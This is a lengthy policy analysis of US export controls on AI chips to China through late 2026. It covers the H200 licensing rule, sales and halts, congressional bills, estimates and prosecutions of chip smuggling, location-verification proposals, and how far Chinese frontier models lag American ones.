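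The BIS rule of 15 January 2026 carried this out by moving chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s to case-by-case review. BIS evidently chose these limits to fit two products, the H200 and the MI325X. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* lists the H200 with a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, and the MI325X with a TPP of 20,800 and bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are well above both limits, so officials still review them under a presumption of denial.

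The Bureau of Industry and Security also limits how many chips a company can sell. The combined TPP of a product's exports to China and Macau may not exceed half that of the units American customers have received for use in the United States. Since every H200 has the same TPP, Nvidia can export one for every two it delivers to those customers. Deliveries count from the product's launch, so Nvidia could count about two years of American H200 sales toward its limit from the rule's first day. A chip designed only for China, as Nvidia's H20 was, could not be exported under this rule because it would have no American sales.

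Exporters must also certify that sales to China will not delay any American order for advanced chips, and that production for China will not use factory capacity that could have made similar or better chips for American users. This is hard to promise if the requirement is read strictly, because TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell chips on versions of the same process, and Nvidia has customers waiting for Blackwells. A company could honestly certify this for chips already in stock, but less easily for new production.

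Besides arranging the laboratory tests of each shipment, the exporter must collect information from the buyer. It must describe the security of the buyer's building and how the buyer checks its own customers, and name any remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. Military users and organisations on the Entity List may not use the chips, even over a network.

If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that the buyer and its cloud customers will not pass on the weights (the parameters) of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba runs a large cloud business and publishes the weights of many of its models. Read literally, the condition means that Alibaba would need BIS's permission to publish the weights of a model it had trained on licensed H200s. BIS can check the exporter's certifications by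 any method it likes, but it is difficult to tell from Washington what a company in Hangzhou is training. IAPS calls the guidelines tough but their enforcement weak, and expects that sales within the 50 percent limit would still improve China's capabilities dramatically.

The 25 percent charge is not in the rule. Mayer Brown (2026) notes that a further measure followed a day after BIS released the rule, and JD Supra identifies this measure as an action under Section 232, a trade law that lets the president put tariffs on imports for national security reasons. The government therefore collects the money when chips enter the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia would not ordinarily need to bring chips for China through the United States. But the new review policy covers only exports from the United States, and the laboratory has to test the chips there. A licensed H200 travels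 from Taiwan to the United States, where the importer pays the tariff, and then to China. The government probably chose an import tariff because it avoids, at least in form, the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

### What reached China

BIS expected the rule to add about 100 licence applications a year. By May 2026 it had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Reuters, but few chips were delivered. In December 2025, before the rule, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had said that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible, and in August NVIDIA told investors to expect no revenue from data-centre processors in China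 in the following quarter.

Beijing was limiting purchases. In July, Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could have permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, according to a report in The Information cited by AsiaOne. The approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. Officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for running finished models.

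That policy weakens the dependence argument. China would use H200s where Chinese chips are weakest and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei and its domestic rivals. It would get useful computing power while Huawei kept most of its customers.

Sales then picked up. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Reuters also reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports.

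These figures are hard to reconcile. Judging by Chinese server prices a year earlier, an H200 then cost about $35,000. At that price, $2.4 billion buys about 70,000 chips, which is consistent with several companies receiving 10,000 each, but 600,000 chips would be worth about $21 billion. Nvidia may not have counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales yet, or Reuters' two sources may have overestimated the number. If the 600,000 figure is right and Nvidia shipped all the chips under the rule, American customers must have received at least 1.2 million H200s.

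On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no plans to resume. Colette Kress, interim chief executive since Huang's resignation the week before, gave no reason. (Huang was chief executive again by the December hearing.) The same day, the company set up a board committee on national security and export controls, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The board's chair, Harvey Jones, said "national security dynamics" were causing major changes in Nvidia's market, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports. Beijing's limits alone could explain the halt, but so could the smuggling investigation, the new remote-access rule or pressure from Congress.

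### How much the H200s would add

The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, so each H200 counts as one H100 in arithmetic performance. An estimate based on Epoch AI's figures for Huawei puts China's own AI chip output in 2026 at 1.1 million H100 equivalents, which serves as a baseline.

| Case | H200s delivered | Addition to China's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the ten approved companies receives 10,000 | 100,000 | 9 percent |
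| Beijing approves the most that The Information reported | 200,000 | 18 percent |
| Beijing lets in the whole reported stock in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 55 percent |

These percentages are probably too low, because Chinese chips tend to achieve less of their theoretical speed than Nvidia's do, and because the H200 reads its memory about 43 percent faster than the H100, which helps it run trained models.

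Even the smallest case matters to the companies involved. A developer with 10,000 H200s could repeat the training of Llama 3.1 in under four months if each chip ran as fast as Meta's H100s did. Frontier models now need more computing power than that, but few Chinese developers have legally had that many good chips in one place.

Opponents and supporters of sales can both cite the largest case, in which China gets 600,000 chips. Opponents can argue that one change in policy would give China more than half as much computing power as its whole chip industry makes in a year. Supporters can answer that China would still be far behind, since those chips and its own output together would provide less than a thirteenth of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026.

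### Chips and rare earths as bargaining tools

The United States and China can each withhold something the other cannot quickly replace. China mines about 70 percent of the world's rare earths and refines about 90 percent. Manufacturers need these metals for the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and many industrial machines.

China had used its minerals this way before. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS announced its controls on HBM and more chipmaking tools, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips, optics and ammunition. The rare-earth rules it announced in October 2025, ten days after the Affiliates Rule, went further by requiring a Chinese licence for some goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. This closely resembled the foreign direct product rule. Beijing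 also said it would review licence applications case by case for rare earths used to make chips at 14 nanometres or below, which could have affected TSMC and, through it, Nvidia.

Trump announced the H200 sales less than six weeks after the meeting with Xi that led both sides to suspend these rules and the Affiliates Rule. Reuters describes the decision to allow the sales as following the trade talks, but neither government has published an agreement that exchanges the sales for the suspensions. If the sales were a concession, they were valuable to China partly because Beijing could decide how many chips to accept.

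This kind of bargaining can get results that a fixed rule can't, and American manufacturers did need the rare earths. But it strengthens the Dutch complaint about giving up tool sales while American companies sell AI chips to China, and exporters have to follow the talks as well as the rules. China has also learned that a new restriction on rare earths can lead the United States to suspend one of its own restrictions.

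### Bills in Congress

Members of both parties have tried to take some of these decisions away from the president. The GAIN AI Act, from the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, would have required chipmakers to serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China and certain other countries. The Senate put it into its defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final version that December. A month later, BIS similarly required exporters to certify that H200 sales would not delay American orders.

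On 4 December 2025, a group of senators from both parties introduced a stricter bill, the SAFE CHIPS Act. For 30 months, it would have required BIS to refuse China any chip better than those already allowed. Trump announced the H200 sales four days after the bill was introduced.

The AI Overwatch Act has got furthest. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed it to give Congress 30 days to block a sale of advanced chips, much as it can with arms sales. In July 2026 House members added it to the annual defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Beijing denounced the bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften the provisions, according to Mills (2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted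 by Nvidia and AMD*). Tiahrt (2026, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*) argued that the provisions would harm the American chip industry and should be left out of the defence bill.

Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle in Congress until he agreed on 3 December to attach all three bills to the defense authorization bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The negotiated text, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (US House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 8 December. Techkoll reports that it was due to go to the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then to both chambers for a final vote. It also reports that Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new controls within days. The controls were not law as of 9 December.

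| Bill | Main provision on chips or tools | Position on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | American buyers come before buyers in China | Not among the three bills in the defence text |
| SAFE CHIPS Act | BIS refuses China better chips for 30 months | Not among the three bills in the defence text |
| AI Overwatch Act | No Blackwell-class chips for China for at least 18 months | In the defence text |
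| Chip Security Act | Measures against smuggling, including checks on where chips are | In the defence text |
| MATCH Act | No sales or servicing of certain chip-making tools | In the defence text |

Banks calls the package the most comprehensive export-control legislation in American history, according to Techkoll. Its immediate effect on chip sales would be more modest, because BIS already presumes denial for Blackwell chips. The ban on Blackwell-class chips would mainly prevent the president from offering them in a negotiation. Trump had said in August 2025 that he might allow a weakened Blackwell chip into China. BIS could keep licensing the H200, which is a generation older and would not be covered by the ban.

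## Finding and stopping smuggled chips

A licensing policy affects only the people who apply for licences. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought AI chips equal to about 660,000 H100s into China, though the true figure could be less than half or more than double that. The estimate is more than half of what the Chinese chip industry is likely to produce in 2026.

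### How chips reach China

Diversion usually starts with a legal sale. A company in a country such as Malaysia orders servers and says it will use them there, and the servers later turn up in China. The middleman is typically a shell company or distributor that relabels the chips, ships them on and then disappears, according to Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

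Nvidia's sales channels make smuggling hard to spot. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a few large distributors that supply many small resellers around the world. Nvidia and the companies that build its chips into servers are not liable for what a reseller does without their knowledge. Foreign resellers are liable under US law, but the Justice Department must have them extradited before it can try them. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) explains that most of the chips are made outside the United States, so American police have few chances to intercept a shipment.

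Chinese law does not forbid selling the chips once they are in the country, so dealers can advertise. Epoch AI cites a July 2024 Wall Street Journal investigation that found more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces.

### Signs of diversion

One sign of smuggling is an order that makes no sense for the buyer's business. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million went to Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Prosecutors in the largest American case say a new customer in Southeast Asia was buying far more servers than it had room to store or use.

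Trade and purchasing records are another source of evidence. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, a report for the research group C4ADS, used them to find 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Chinese universities and research institutes also bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026 as part of larger contracts. These amounts are tiny compared with those in the criminal cases, but the records only include chips named in the paperwork.

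Inspectors can visit a data centre and count its servers, but replicas can make the count misleading. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly sent the real servers to China, then filled the site with non-working replicas with serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment works and that nobody has tampered with its labels.

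The US government has also hidden tracking devices in some shipments it thought likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker in the packaging works only until someone unpacks the server.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

In October 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would enter China illegally that year. CNAS (2025) gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about a tenth of the computing power China acquired that year for training models, though CNAS thought anything from 1 to 40 percent was possible.

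Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways and combined the results. It began by listing every public allegation from 2024 and 2025 that someone had diverted chips to China or could not account for them, which came to about 282,000 H100 equivalents. It reduced this for allegations that might be false and chips that might not have arrived, and then increased it for smuggling that nobody had noticed:

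total smuggled = known smuggling ÷ share detected

The share of smuggling that investigators detect is largely guesswork. Epoch AI uses a median of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent, drawing on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Suppose the true allegations add up to 150,000 H100 equivalents. Total smuggling would then be about 190,000 if investigators detect 80 percent of it, 600,000 if they detect 25 percent, and 1.5 million if they detect 10 percent. Uncertainty about this share accounts for most of the width of Epoch AI's range for total smuggling.

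The other method starts from the market inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000), and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gives a median estimate of about 700,000 H100 equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the method based on allegations.

Epoch AI also compares its results with those of CNAS and of an analyst at ChinaTalk. The brackets give 90 percent ranges.

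| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

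The best-known figures, 140,000 and 660,000, are closer than they look because CNAS counted chips for one year, while Epoch AI measured computing power over two. Epoch AI also assumes that smugglers moved newer chips. It thinks about half of those smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and it counts a B200, one of the Blackwell chips, as more than two H100s.

The agreement on the number of chips is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimates share assumptions. The ChinaTalk analyst started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took most of its dealer figures from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. Epoch AI's list of allegations also depends heavily on Supermicro and Megaspeed, which together account for about 90 percent of the computing power on it.

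### The criminal cases

On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into a network that had dealt in about 7,000 H100s and H200s worth $160 million, according to the website Live in the Future. Some of those chips may not have reached China. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s as having reached China, based on a plea deal made by Hao Global, one of the companies in the case.

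The largest case concerns Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan Liaw, one of its founders (Fortune, 2026). They accuse Liaw and two others of arranging for a front company in Southeast Asia to buy $2.5 billion of servers and of sending most of them on to China. According to Epoch AI, the indictment gives a firm figure for shipments to China only for April and May 2025, when servers worth $510 million went there. Live in the Future reports that one defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, fled to Asia and is still a fugitive, and that prosecutors charged two former Supermicro logistics managers in April.

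Days after Liaw's arrest, an FBI investigation into another scheme led to three arrests. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that the suspects had ordered 750 servers worth about $170 million and falsely certified that the servers were not for China.

Fortune also describes a smaller case, in which prosecutors say two men used a fake property company in Tampa, Florida, as a front. They allegedly shipped 400 A100s through Thailand and Malaysia, but officers stopped two later attempts, involving ten supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s.

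| Case | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | About 7,000 chips, $160 million | Plea deal by Hao Global |
| Florida property company | 400 A100s shipped, two further attempts stopped | Charges |
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion of servers, with $510 million specified as reaching China | Indictment, with one defendant a fugitive |
| Order for 750 servers | $170 million | Three arrests |
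| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for | Reporting and official scrutiny |

Prosecuting a repeat offender can also reveal earlier shipments, because investigators can search the company's past records. But prosecution does little about the chips already delivered.

### Megaspeed and Jensen Huang

The evidence on Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, comes mostly from journalists. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. The hardware was worth at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia's staff listed the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, they found the equivalent of about 86,000 processors.

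The missing 50,000 chips could be in China, in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. Kondi found that Megaspeed has a web of owners who may have ties to China. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 federal investigators were looking into whether Nvidia chips had been unlawfully rerouted. None of these accounts mentions a criminal charge against Megaspeed.

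That month the scandal reached Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had not disclosed a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of having connections to Chinese intelligence, but he disputes that she is a Chinese asset. He lost his post after press reports about his personal conduct, and Nvidia reinstated him less than two weeks later, on 23 November. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that during his absence President Trump called him twice and Vice President Vance offered to have officials reassure the company's board. According to *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026), the November rule on remote access and on sales to five higher-risk countries was the first policy response to the scandal.

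House members questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Two days later, he told the Senate Banking Committee in public testimony that he believed "that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips to China. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to CyberScoop. He now blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026), and maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

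Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Jensen Huang of having "repeatedly lied" to the public and to investors, according to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Mollman and Feldman report that the committee plans to continue investigating. It has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

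The indictments had already made large-scale smuggling hard to deny, so Huang's admission adds little. It doesn't show whether Nvidia knew that Megaspeed might be passing on its chips, or ignored signs of it.

### What BIS can check

BIS looks for diversion in trade and licensing data, intelligence reports, tips from companies and voluntary confessions, according to Tavenner. It also carries out end-use checks, in which an official visits a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be.

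The agency is small for this job. In 2024 it had fewer than 600 employees and about a dozen export control officers abroad, and it could carry out somewhat more than 1,000 end-use checks a year. Those checks must cover every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts, and the officers abroad cover whole regions.

The budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is growing quickly. BIS had about $191 million in 2025. The Trump administration asked for $450 million for fiscal year 2027, and the Senate's spending bill would provide $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The Senate's figure is a sixth of the value of the alleged Supermicro scheme alone. Avellar and Grunewald think even the full request would be too little, partly because BIS's technology is outdated.

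BIS is also becoming stricter. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) finds that penalties are rising while government training for exporters has slowed. The slowdown in training may be a mistake, since honest resellers need to know how to recognize a front company. The Senate passed a bill in May 2026 to reward people who report illegal exports, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). Informers could help BIS considerably with schemes like the one alleged at Supermicro, where employees knew things that no inspector could see.

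### Checking a chip's location by its response time

BIS could monitor far more chips than its officers can visit if it could verify their locations remotely. GPS is poorly suited to this because its signals do not get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake. Researchers have instead proposed measuring how quickly a chip responds to a message.

The chip holds a secret cryptographic key. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it, which proves that this particular chip answered and that nobody recorded the reply in advance. The server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

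maximum distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels to the chip and back. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres away. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there or anywhere on the Chinese mainland. The true distance is smaller than 1,500 kilometres, because light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre and the chip takes time to sign its reply.

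A slow answer proves much less, because network traffic or an indirect cable route can delay a reply even from a chip in the next building. The server therefore has to repeat the test and keep the shortest delay. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that several servers in different places can narrow down the location. The test must be more precise for data centres near a border. For one in northern Vietnam, 100 kilometres from China, even a server right beside it would need an answer within two-thirds of a millisecond to rule out that the chip had been moved across the border.

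A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to a location check but cannot make it arrive faster than light, so the easier target is the key that identifies the chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, warns that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. A computer in Malaysia could then reply in place of a chip in Shenzhen. The paper proposes identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware, a method that recognised up to 100 percent of chips in small tests.

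IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concluded that developers could add location checks fairly cheaply through software alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites that research for a cost below $1 million over several years, with several dozen landmark servers. Transformer reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or about $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Both estimates are small compared with the value of the chips.

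Researchers at CSET, a centre at Georgetown University, compared this method with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than this method did, one of the researchers told Tavenner. The researchers still want inspections as a follow-up, because a late or missing reply helps BIS decide where to look but does not prove a crime.

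### Objections to location checks

In 2025, Beijing questioned the security of Nvidia's products, and Nvidia replied that they contained no "kill switches" or back doors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of a bill to require checks on chips, points out that the bill does not let officials require a mechanism that could disable a chip. That addresses the fear of a remote off switch but not the risk of ordinary software bugs, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy fears that the mechanism for these checks would give attackers new ways in.

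The loss of privacy would be small if the system worked as its designers intend. The server receives only a rough distance, with no information about what the chip is computing, and the buyer has already told the exporter where the chips will be. Foreign customers may still dislike American tracking enough to prefer Huawei, although Huawei cannot make nearly enough chips to replace Nvidia's. Supporters argue that BIS could approve more exports if it could check where chips went.

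A harder objection is that a chip's location reveals little about who is using it. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks would catch a server moved to Shenzhen, but officials need customer checks to catch a Beijing developer renting one in Singapore. Location checks also do not work for chips in shipping crates or warehouses, as Avellar and Grunewald note, and they cannot bring back chips already in China.

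The industry also doubts that the technology is ready. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's engineers may be more confident. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. In December 2025, though, the company had announced a monitoring tool that could show customers which country their chips are in.

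### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and a group of House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, a week after Liaw's arrest, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*.

The committee's version tells the Commerce Department to require some "chip security mechanism" on exported chips within a year, instead of the original bill's 180 days. The department could choose response-time checks, but it could also choose another method, such as regular audits at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, so a dishonest buyer could prepare for them. The replicas in the Supermicro case suggest that this weakness is real. If the department chose audits alone, it would be relying on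 the kind of check that the defendants in that case allegedly fooled.

Representative Bill Huizenga's version of the act, which he offered as an amendment to the defence bill in June (Huizenga 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*), starts with an assessment of which mechanisms would work. The act is in the negotiated defence bill, which Congress had not passed as of 9 December. Even if the bill becomes law that month, a one-year deadline would put the first mandatory checks at the end of 2027.

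## How much the controls have slowed Chinese frontier AI

Most estimates in 2026 put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. Some gap would probably exist without the controls, so these estimates do not measure the controls' effect. That effect is the difference between the models China has and the ones it would have had if its companies had been free to buy any chip they could afford, and nobody can observe the second group.

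The available evidence only partly shows how much the controls have slowed Chinese frontier AI. Each country's share of the world's compute shows whether China is short of chips, though a shortage can come from lack of money as well as from export rules. Training compute shows how much computing a developer put into a single model, but outsiders usually have to estimate it. Test results show how far apart the finished models are, but not why. Chinese developers know best what held up a particular model, but the press mostly quotes them anonymously, and they may want to influence Beijing, Washington or their investors.

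It is hard to compare the gap between Chinese and American models before and after the first rules of October 2022, because there is little data from before them. The rules came out less than two months before ChatGPT, when few people were scoring Chinese chatbots against American ones, and Epoch AI's series on the gap starts in 2023.

### Shares of the world's compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. China had about 18 percent of the chips, so its average chip had about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. Sun Media's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the data, puts the American share at 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

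Customs records are least reliable for smuggled chips, which Epoch AI thinks made up roughly a third of China's compute by the end of 2025. Chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia or Japan count towards the host country's share. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also warns that peak speed, the usual basis for such counts, does not fully measure what the chips can do.

The largest Chinese and American data centres differ even more in computing power than the national totals do. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s. That is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

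Money explains part of the difference. Brookings notes that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in one year. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. But their low revenue is partly a result of the chip shortage, which limits how many customers they can serve.

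### The training compute of leading models

Epoch AI has also estimated the training compute of many models and scored them on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The table shows models released in 2025.

| Model | Developer | Training operations | Confidence in the estimate | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
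| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba (China) | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot (China) | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 145.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | DeepSeek (China) | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 141.8 |

Kimi K2 Thinking used about a sixteenth as much compute as GPT-5, which came out three months earlier. Compute and score are only loosely related, though. Grok 4 used more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored lower.

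A training run of Grok 4's size is still possible in China. If the chips at Horinger worked as efficiently as Meta's H100s did, the site could finish one in about six months. Colossus 2 could do it in under two weeks. An American developer with that much capacity can run several large experiments, including some that fail, in the time a Chinese developer needs for one.

### How many months behind

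By Epoch AI's index, American developers have made every leading model since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

In April 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations, treating the models as students and the test tasks as questions. It estimates one capability level for each model and one difficulty level for each task:

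chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))

Software then finds the levels that best fit the results. CAISI used 16 sets of tests and 35 models for its trend over time, and gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 on the resulting scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so if DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving one, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

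DeepSeek's own results placed V4 level with American models released about two months before it, while CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, released eight months before. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 scored 90 percent on a well-known set of science questions, against 96 percent for GPT-5.5. On a programming test that CAISI had never published, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not, so unpublished tests are better evidence. Readers might suspect CAISI of favouring American models because it, like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department, but it chose its tests before it saw the results.

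SPAR Research's *Close, But How Close?* compared 194 pairs of scores and found that the scores developers reported were about 5 percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. It also found that the gap between the two countries' best models ranged from 1.4 to 6.8 percent, depending on the measure.

The gap has narrowed on cybersecurity tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute compared models with openly available weights, including the Chinese GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with American companies' closed models. In 70 narrow tests, the open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, according to Import AI (2026). The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap was somewhat longer for tasks with many steps.

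Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at designing web pages in Arena, a service that ranks models by users' preferences. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 trailed the best American models in tests of hacking ability. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, K3 never gained full control, while the best American models did so about 20 times. The evaluators called these tests preliminary and ran only a few of them. They had also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do.

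Both results can be right. People who vote on web pages judge style and polish on tasks that many models do well, whereas a network attack fails if the model makes one bad mistake in a long series of steps. Long, difficult tasks probably matter more for military or economic power.

All these gaps depend on release dates, so they miss models that a developer has finished and kept to itself.

### A simple model of the lag

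A short formula connects the compute figures to the gap in months. "Effective compute" means the number of operations a developer can run, multiplied by how much its methods get out of each one. Suppose the leader always has k times as much effective compute as the follower, and both grow by a factor of r each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown k times over:

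lag in years = ln(k) ÷ ln(r)

With k = 5 and r = 10, the lag is 1.61 ÷ 2.30 = 0.70 years, or about eight months.

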